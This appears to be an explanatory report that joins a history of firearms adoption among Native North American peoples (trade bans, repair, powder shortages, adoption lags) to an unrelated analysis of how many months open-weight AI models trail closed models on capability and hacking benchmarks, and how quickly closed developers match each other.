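Native warriors learned the matchlock's weaknesses by facing it in battle. During their first war with the English, in 1609–1614, the Powhatans prayed for rain to stop the colonists' matchlocks, which needed a burning cord to fire. A flintlock needed no cord, so it suited an ambush much better.

Early guns were often unreliable beyond about 45 metres and fired more slowly than a good archer, who could shoot up to a dozen aimed arrows a minute. These drawbacks mattered little to men who fired from close range and then rushed in with hatchets. Silverman adds that undergrowth deflected arrows but not bullets, and that bullets shattered bone, whereas Native healers could treat many arrow wounds. Hunters also liked guns because a musket ball could drop a deer where it stood. By the 1660s, Dutch gunsmiths were apparently making a gun for Native customers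 that weighed about 3.4 kg, half as much as many European muskets.

The historian Patrick Malone argued in *The Skulking Way of War* (1991) that Native people in New England recognised the flintlock's advantages sooner than the colonists did. Fabel (1992), in a review of the book, accepts this but suspects that Malone exaggerates how badly the colonists shot. Later research also makes the colonists look less backward. Naumec finds that English soldiers in the Pequot War carried matchlocks less often than early flintlocks or wheellocks, which struck sparks with a spinning wheel. In Virginia, a 1625 inventory listed 57 matchlocks and more than 900 other guns, mostly flintlocks. But archaeologists found matchlock parts on a Pequot War battlefield, so the changeover was incomplete in 1637. Both groups were well ahead of European armies, which kept using matchlocks for decades.

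### Rival sellers and failed bans

In 1618 the governor of Virginia threatened to execute any colonist who taught an Indian to shoot, as well as the Indian who was taught. The Dutch also made selling guns to Native people a capital crime, but even senior officials ignored the law. Governor Peter Stuyvesant explained in 1654 that if the Dutch refused to sell, the Mohawks would buy from the English and the colony would lose the Mohawks' friendship.

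Other sellers were just as hard to stop. Colonists in New Sweden, on the Delaware River, sold guns to the Susquehannocks. After the Dutch conquered the colony in 1655, Swedish smugglers switched to Dutch suppliers. The English colony of Maryland then decided that arming the Susquehannocks was safer than fighting them. The French relaxed their own restrictions after the defeat of the Wendat.

Native leaders used this competition to demand better terms. In 1692, when New York gave Haudenosaunee delegates powder and shot but no guns, they asked, "Shall we throw them at the Enemy?" They pointed out that the governor of Canada gave his allies both guns and ammunition.

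Guns spread slowly where Spain controlled the trade. Most Native people in the Southwest had few guns until the mid-nineteenth century or later. Silverman blames Spanish restrictions and the poverty of the colonies there. In Florida, the Spanish gave the Native people at their missions hardly any guns, and gunmen allied with Carolina carried off about 1,300 captives in one of their expeditions between 1703 and 1705.

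### What Native gunsmiths could and could not do

Many Native men learned to keep a gun working. Graves in Rhode Island show that Wampanoags made gunflints, lead shot and the moulds for casting it. Bradford wrote that Native gunmen also had spare parts. Some had forges. When English soldiers attacked a camp on the Connecticut River in May 1676, they destroyed two that Metacom's allies were using to mend guns.

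Serious repairs often still required a colonial smith, which could be dangerous. In about 1619, the governor of Virginia sent an interpreter to steal springs from the locks of guns that the Powhatan leader Opechancanough had acquired. When Opechancanough sent the broken guns to the English for repair, the governor kept them. The Mohawks went to Fort Orange for major repairs, new guns and powder. In 1659 they complained that it was "unbrotherly" of the Dutch to charge them for repairs and make them wait.

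Making barrels and locks was much harder. Native metalworkers had shaped copper for centuries but did not smelt or forge iron before Europeans came, so they lacked the skills that helped Japanese swordsmiths copy the arquebus quickly. They also had little reason to start a gun industry while imports were affordable. In 1735 an English gun cost ten deerskins in the Southeast, where a hunter typically traded 30 to 60 skins a year. West African smiths knew how to work iron, yet imports still supplied nearly all their region's guns.

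Powder was the greater long-term weakness. In 1716 the governor of New France recommended giving his Native allies 600 guns and about 18 tonnes of powder every year, or about 30 kg of powder for each new gun.

### When the powder ran out

Metacom's coalition was well armed but lacked a secure supply of munitions. The English had often sold guns illegally, but they enforced their wartime ban on sales unusually well. In January 1676 they captured Joshua Tift, an Englishman who had fought for the Narragansetts. He testified that their powder was generally "gone and spent", but that Metacom had promised them more from the French.

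Metacom went to the Albany area that month with 400 to 500 fighting men, probably to buy powder and win over the Mohawks. The Mohawks attacked him instead and killed several of his men. The coastal peoples had no other supplier as dependable as those of the Haudenosaunee or Chickasaws.

The coalition kept fighting at first despite the powder shortage. In the areas where the Narragansetts were most active, recorded attacks on the English rose from 8 in the last four months of 1675 to 24 in the first four of 1676. The fighters captured some powder and bought more through Mahican traders on the Hudson. But by that summer, English forces had also destroyed their food, kept them from planting and exposed them to hunger and disease. The lack of powder made a long war harder to sustain, but its effect cannot be separated from that of starvation.

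Colonists could run out of gunpowder too. In the mid-1620s, Virginia's officials feared that the Powhatans might destroy the colony in a day if they learned how little powder it had. England sent more, but the Powhatans had no comparable supplier.

### How much did guns matter?

Silverman, in *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America*, argues that Native people wanted guns because guns killed effectively, and that unequal access to them decided which peoples rose and which fell. He is replying to some historians who have argued that the main attraction was the noise and smoke, which frightened enemies. The defeat of the Wendat supports him, but the Jesuits who blamed Dutch guns had an interest in getting France to send more help, and the Haudenosaunee seem to have been winning wars before they had guns. The 1660s provide better evidence, because the Haudenosaunee stopped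 winning so easily once their enemies were armed.

Guns mattered less in wars against colonists. The Pequots won nearly all their fights in the first six months of the Pequot War, relying mainly on bows, ambushes and quick withdrawals. Fausz argues that imported disease did more than muskets to secure the English colonies, and cites an estimate that epidemics killed 75% of southern New England's Native people between 1616 and 1619. Malone attributes Native defeats to smaller numbers, fewer supplies, disunity and the colonists' fortified houses. Diplomacy could also be decisive, as it was for Metacom near Albany.

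Silverman largely agrees that guns did not decide the conquest. When the Lakota leader Crazy Horse surrendered to the United States in 1877, his men handed over 147 guns, mostly excellent rifles or the carbines American soldiers used. Hunger and attacks on their camps had worn them down. Guns therefore seem to have mattered most in wars between Native peoples, when only one side was well armed.

### The Native North American lags

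The lags to a first local copy and to mass production are censored, meaning that the count of years stops when each people lost most of its land or independence. The Haudenosaunee lag to wide use would be only 10 to 20 years if counted from the early 1630s, when Dutch flintlocks became available. The New England and Chickasaw lags may be too short, because both peoples probably encountered guns before the dates given here.

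| Event | Haudenosaunee | Southern New England | Powhatans | Chickasaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 1609 | By 1620 | 1607 | By 1686 |
| First use | About 1635–1640 (26–31 years) | 1628–1637 (8–17 years) | 1618–1622 (11–15 years) | 1686–1702 (0–16 years) |
| First local copy | None known by 1783 (at least 174 years) | None known by 1676 (at least 56 years) | None known by 1646 (at least 39 years) | None known by 1837 (at least 151 years) |
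| Wide use | 1641–1649 (32–40 years) | 1637–1675 (17–55 years) | Unknown | By 1702 (up to 16 years) |
| Mass production | None known by 1783 (at least 174 years) | None known by 1676 (at least 56 years) | None known by 1646 (at least 39 years) | None known by 1837 (at least 151 years) |

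## How many months do open-weight models trail the best closed models?

The leading open-weight models of 2026 matched closed models released two to eight months before them. Most estimates fall between four and seven months. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and disagree about when an open-weight model has caught up. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so they are probably further behind on unfamiliar work than the shorter estimates suggest.

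Three Chinese companies, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, made most of the open-weight models in these comparisons. The closed models are mostly American: OpenAI's GPT and o-series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### Looking back from one score

An open-weight model's lag is usually measured as the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored as high. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, fell just short of that with 150.2. The first closed model in the table to score at least 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

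A few closed models in the table have no score. One is Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4 that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If it had reached 151.6, the lag would be 284 days. Such a high score is unlikely, because Grok 4 scored 147.4, and where the table has scores for both the ordinary and "Pro" versions of an OpenAI model, the Pro version is at most 1.6 points better.

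The error ranges matter more because they overlap. Epoch's range is 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two may be equally good. The next table shows how small changes in the scores affect the lag.

| Assumption | First closed model that counts as ahead | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 is really only as good as GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
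| All the scores are exactly right | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro is really no better than Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| The GPT-5.2 models are no better either | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

An error of less than three points could therefore move the answer from about five months to less than three or more than eight.

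Overlapping ranges do not always indicate a tie, because the errors are partly shared. Kimi K2.6's range and Gemini 3 Pro's both extend about eight points above the score and only about three below it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty would move both models' scores up or down together. If every overlap counted as a tie, the lag would be zero, because Kimi K2.6's range overlaps even with that of GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model with a score on the day Kimi K2.6 came out.

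Epoch deals with this by resampling its benchmark results. It repeatedly draws a random set of results, recalculates every model's score from that set, and checks which of the two models scores higher. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two days averaged four months.

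The 5% rule is generous, since an open-weight model could lose 94 draws out of 100 and still count as matching the closed one. Requiring the open-weight model's own score to be higher is closer to what most people mean by catching up, and when Epoch did this, the average lag rose to six months.

A model's score, and therefore its measured lag, can also change when Epoch AI updates its index. In the October 2025 table, the first Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed ten months before Kimi K2 came out. In the May 2026 table, the same Kimi K2 scores 140.6, a level closed models first reached with o1, about seven months before Kimi K2's release.

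### Why the gap grows between releases

An open-weight model's score stays the same after release, so the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher and author, gives an example in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. He chose that index because the tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions.

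When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the 29 days since.

| Open-weight model | Gap at release | Gap on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | Overtaken by Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
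| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

This explains much of the difference between Raschka's figures and Epoch's. Raschka measures each model's gap at release, when it is shortest, while Epoch averages the gap over every day, including those just before a new model arrives. If Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, as planned, and no other open-weight model beat it before 4 November, its gap would have grown from 95 days to about 195. The average would have been about 145 days, or nearly five months, which is within Epoch's range of four to six.

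Amazon Ergo's gap is longer because it was the best American open-weight model, not the best overall. A user who couldn't or wouldn't run a Chinese model was therefore almost six months behind in December 2026 instead of three. People with ordinary computers had to wait longer still. Epoch AI estimates on its page *Open-weight models* that, as of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

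### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, produced one of the longest estimates of the lag. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released in August 2025, which put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

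CAISI combined its test results with a model from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A simple average would penalise a student who happened to sit a hard paper. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. In the version CAISI used, the chance that a model solves a task is:

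p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. According to the formula, if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

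The individual results are less uniform than one score implies.

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | Public | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% |
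| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on mathematics and science, slightly behind on SWE-Bench Verified, and far behind on ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. The overall gap therefore depends on how much weight those last three tests carry, and someone who mainly wanted help with mathematics would see almost no gap. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and weighted the tests equally within each area. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in this evaluation, CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking test, and PortBench was one of two software tests. If we apply CAISI's weights to these results alone, the three tests make up half the total.

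There are other reasons for caution. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so outsiders can't check it. The formula also assumes that each model has a single level of ability, which fits poorly when a model is strong in one subject and weak in another. Finally, CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are lower than the official ones, by about six points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This difference probably matters little, because it affects the closed models about equally and CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro the same way.

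CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that favoured American models. Every leading model scores above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly reveal even a large gap. The tests that still separate the models deserve more attention, although "eight months" oversimplifies their results.

Part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Kimi K2.6's five comes from the choice of closed model to count from. On Epoch's index, the best closed score hardly rose between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5, so its lag is 153 days if we count from the first closed model that beat it, but 256 days, or more than eight months, if we count from GPT-5. CAISI counted from GPT-5 because that was the closed model DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled.

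### GLM-5.2 and the apparent drop to six months

Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The assessment found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, released a little over four months before GLM-5.2.

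The fall from eight months to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. On seven of the eight tests that CAISI reports for both models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within about two points of each other, and most of these differences are smaller than the margin of error. GLM-5.2 is clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, where it scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it also left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added a second hacking test. Some of the two-month fall may therefore come from the change in tests.

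Z.ai again rated its own model more favorably, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, however, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Both companies' results may be accurate for the tests they chose, but a developer can choose tests on which its model does well.

### Gaps on hacking tests

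The gap between open-weight and closed models has been estimated separately more times for hacking than for any other subject. Governments care about the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare before people can download a model with the same abilities, remove its safeguards and use it where no developer can monitor or block them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

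They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

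The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. On long attacks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind, and AISI's headline range fits only GLM-5.2. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill.

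AISI gave every model the same limit on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, but an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. At list prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times and keep the best attempt, so the gap may be shorter for a fixed budget. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly.

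Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how the choice of measure affects whether a model has "caught up", though it gives no lag in months.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
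| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 had caught up if the standard is completing the network attack at least once, but it was still well behind at completing it reliably and at taking full control through a browser flaw.

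The testers' combined estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability also has a wide error range, because it rests on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores themselves depend on the details of the test. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. The choice of release date can also shift the lag by up to 11 days, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

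By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into an index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier, a gap at the upper end of AISI's range from July. Closed models had improved unusually sharply in April, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its earlier results did not show how quickly open-weight models would follow. Epoch's longer gap may reflect that jump, but it could also come from the different set of tests.

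### Public tests, private tests and bad hosting

A model may do well on a public test because its developer tuned it to that kind of task or because its training data included the questions, sometimes with the answers. Both are less likely if the questions are secret.

Researchers who compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that the open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch's index relies on public results, and Epoch warns that this may make its estimate of the gap too short.

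Private tests have problems too. Testers often avoid the Chinese developers' own services, because sending the questions there could leak them. They instead rent the model from another company, which may run it badly. A small setup error can go unnoticed and lower the model's scores, which would make the gap look longer. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores. However, those checks used science and mathematics questions, so they might have missed a fault that appears only in long tasks.

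Some private tests are not entirely private either. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Anyone who tests a closed model on ARC-AGI has to send the puzzles to the model developer's servers. If this exposure helped closed models, they would have reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap would again look longer than it is.

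The two groups of tests may also differ in more than secrecy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public. Most of the tests on which it kept up were sets of short-answer questions, while most of the others involved long practical tasks or unfamiliar puzzles. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was widest on reasoning tests, but all three of those were private, so the researchers could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of secrecy.

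The study's method also tends to produce longer gaps than Epoch's or Raschka's. The researchers divided each benchmark into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. Suppose closed models pass 20% in July and 40% in November, and the first open-weight model to pass either level scores 42% the following April. The gaps are then nine and five months, for an average of seven. Measuring only from when a closed model first reached 42% would give five months or less. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, contributed a gap of about ten months in this way, although the model as a whole was not that far behind.

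The same method produced both the public and the private figures, so the method cannot easily explain the difference between them. The study and the PortBench results together make it likely that public tests understate the gap, but it is less certain that they understate it by half.

### Is the gap getting shorter?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, divide the recent history of AI into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In their account, each era begins when a closed developer introduces a new kind of model, and open-weight developers then work out how to copy it. They report that the time needed to catch up has halved with each era.

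The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. By their measure, an open-weight model caught up after 8.5 months. The third began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which could do long coding jobs reliably. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

A trend across three eras includes only two changes, and the size of the second depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured that way, the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is not a halving. The 8.5-month figure is also disputable. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, still fell short of o1-preview, and that only an updated version in May closed the gap. Raschka's index puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, which is exactly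 the time between the release of o1-preview and the January version. The lag is therefore either about four months or more than eight, depending on which version of DeepSeek-R1 counts as catching up.

Other evidence suggests the gap is growing. Epoch's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The 17-benchmark study found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The account by Cloutier and colleagues may partly explain the disagreement. If the gap opens and closes in cycles, it will appear to grow when measured from just after open-weight developers catch up, and to shrink when measured from just after a breakthrough by a closed-model developer.

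| Source | Models or period | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General, mostly public | 4 months on average; 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General, some private | 8 months |
| 17-benchmark study | First half of 2026 | Public / private | 4–6 / 8–10 months |
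| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General / hacking | About 6 / 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 months at release; 3 a month later |

The first two rows describe models that developers replaced long ago. The other rows show no clear trend, because almost all use different tests or different definitions of catching up. AISI's results are the best evidence that the gap has shrunk on one subject, since it ran similar tests in 2025 and 2026. However, its 2025 results are internal, and its ranges for the two years overlap.

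### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Most of the estimates in the table are backward-looking. They measure how long ago closed models reached the current level of the best open-weight model. People who worry about a closed developer's lead usually want the forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach the current level of the best closed model.

Once an open-weight model has caught up, the same two release dates can give both the backward-looking and the forward-looking gap. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, matched o1-preview, released in September 2024, after 130 days. The backward-looking gap in January was therefore 130 days. The forward-looking gap in September was also 130 days, though nobody could have known that at the time.

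The two measures can also differ within a single set of scores. In Epoch's May 2026 table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's level, and it came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6 and every other open-weight model with a score were still below Gemini 3 Pro on 28 May, 191 days after its release, though Kimi K2.6 was only slightly below. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to score higher than GPT-5, 256 days after GPT-5 came out. Another Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, had scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5 two weeks earlier.

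When a forward-looking gap is still open, its full length is unknown (a censored lag), and leaving it out makes open-weight developers look faster than they are. The 17-benchmark study avoids this by dating each gap to the release of the open-weight model that closed it. Its figures for different years are therefore comparable, but they cover only leads that have ended.

A backward-looking gap also does not measure how far ahead the closed frontier is now. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 500, because the gap depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. An open-weight model could take much more or less than 93 days to reach 368.

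## How quickly do closed developers match each other, and what do unreleased models hide?

When a closed developer set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2025 or 2026, another company typically took about three months to match it, or a little over two months if near-ties count. Open-weight developers are slower. They took about eight months to pass GPT-5, while Google took 103 days. These lags are the times between public releases, and developers may finish a model months before releasing it.

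### Record-holders and the rivals that caught them

We can measure the lag by counting the days from the release of each record-setting model to the release of the first model from a different company that scored at least as high. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. GPT-5 Pro beat it in October but doesn't count because it is also an OpenAI model. The first rival to reach 150.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, 103 days after GPT-5.

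OpenAI took 23 days to pass Gemini 3 Pro in turn, releasing GPT-5.2 on 11 December. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, stayed ahead of other companies' models for 47 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

| Record-holder | Released | Score | First equal from another company | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 16 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
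| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 days |
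| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | None by 13 August 2026 | At least 65 days |

The median of the eleven lags is between 96 and 103 days, however long Claude Fable 5's lag turns out to be. The lags are not independent, because four of them end with the release of Gemini 3 Pro. If Google had released it a month later, the lags for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro would have been about a month longer, but those for o3 and o3-pro would have been only six days longer, because Claude Opus 4.5 beat o3 and o3-pro on 24 November.

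Epoch AI measures a different quantity, how long each model led the index, and gets a shorter figure. The 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. That count ends a model's lead even when its own developer replaces it, as OpenAI often did, so a company can lead for longer than any of its models. OpenAI led for 216 days in 2025 and, after 23 days behind Google, for another 180 days from December. During that second period, rivals took between six weeks and four months to match each of its records, but by then OpenAI usually had a better model.

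GPT-4 had a much longer lead. It came out on 14 March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did, 352 days later. No model since has led for even 100 days.

Tiny differences in score can change an individual lag by months. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days. Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. That shortfall equals about four days of progress, but it increases o3's lag from 84 days to 216. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points after 56 days. If we count any score within half a point as equal, the median lag falls to 65–70 days.

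Updates to the index can change these lags too, as they did for Kimi K2, so the median is more trustworthy than any single lag. GPT-5.3 Codex is an extreme case. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the first rival to beat it was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 14 days. In the next table, which ends in June, it was Claude Opus 4.7, after 70 days, and by September it was Claude Opus 4.8, after 112 days.

Later in 2026 the lead was at times even shorter. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, at about 40% of the cost per task. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, eight days before that report.

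### Finished models that nobody outside can use

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and a rival releases an equal model on 1 August. The public lag is four months, but if the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, the actual lag is seven months.

The rival may also have held its model back. If it took three months to test the model before release, it finished on 1 May, four months after the leader, and the public lag is correct. If it took five months, it finished on 1 March and was only two months behind. In general:

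real lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

Public lags therefore understate the true gap when the leader waits longer than its rival to release a model, and overstate it when the rival waits longer. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that the public lag between open-weight and closed models is probably an underestimate, because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Between two closed developers, the error could go either way.

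OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record among released models. If the December version of o3 was already as good as the released one, Google never led, and rivals took 333 days to match o3 rather than 216. But OpenAI may have improved the model before releasing it, so 333 days is an upper estimate of the lag counted from the announcement.

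The spread of GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI published in May 2020, is an older example. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied nine large language models to learn how other developers acquired models similar to GPT-3. He looked for models trained to predict text with at least 10²³ calculations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed, and then compared their abilities separately. Two of the nine, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, appear to be failed attempts to match GPT-3.

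Meta released OPT-175B, a successful copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Cottier allowed a replica's performance to differ from the original's by about 2%, partly because OPT-175B's developers had called their model comparable to GPT-3. The threshold was therefore partly fitted to this case, and a stricter one might have given a longer lag.

Google's DeepMind trained Gopher, a more capable model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, about seven months after GPT-3's publication. It kept Gopher private until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements would have overestimated DeepMind's lag, putting it at 18 months.

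### How long did Claude Mythos Preview stay ahead?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The model is missing from the table of record-holders. An early version has a hacking score, but a general score requires results on at least four of the general index's benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Claude Fable 5, a related and publicly available model, took the general record 63 days after the announcement. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic held the lead in April, though the public record doesn't show it.

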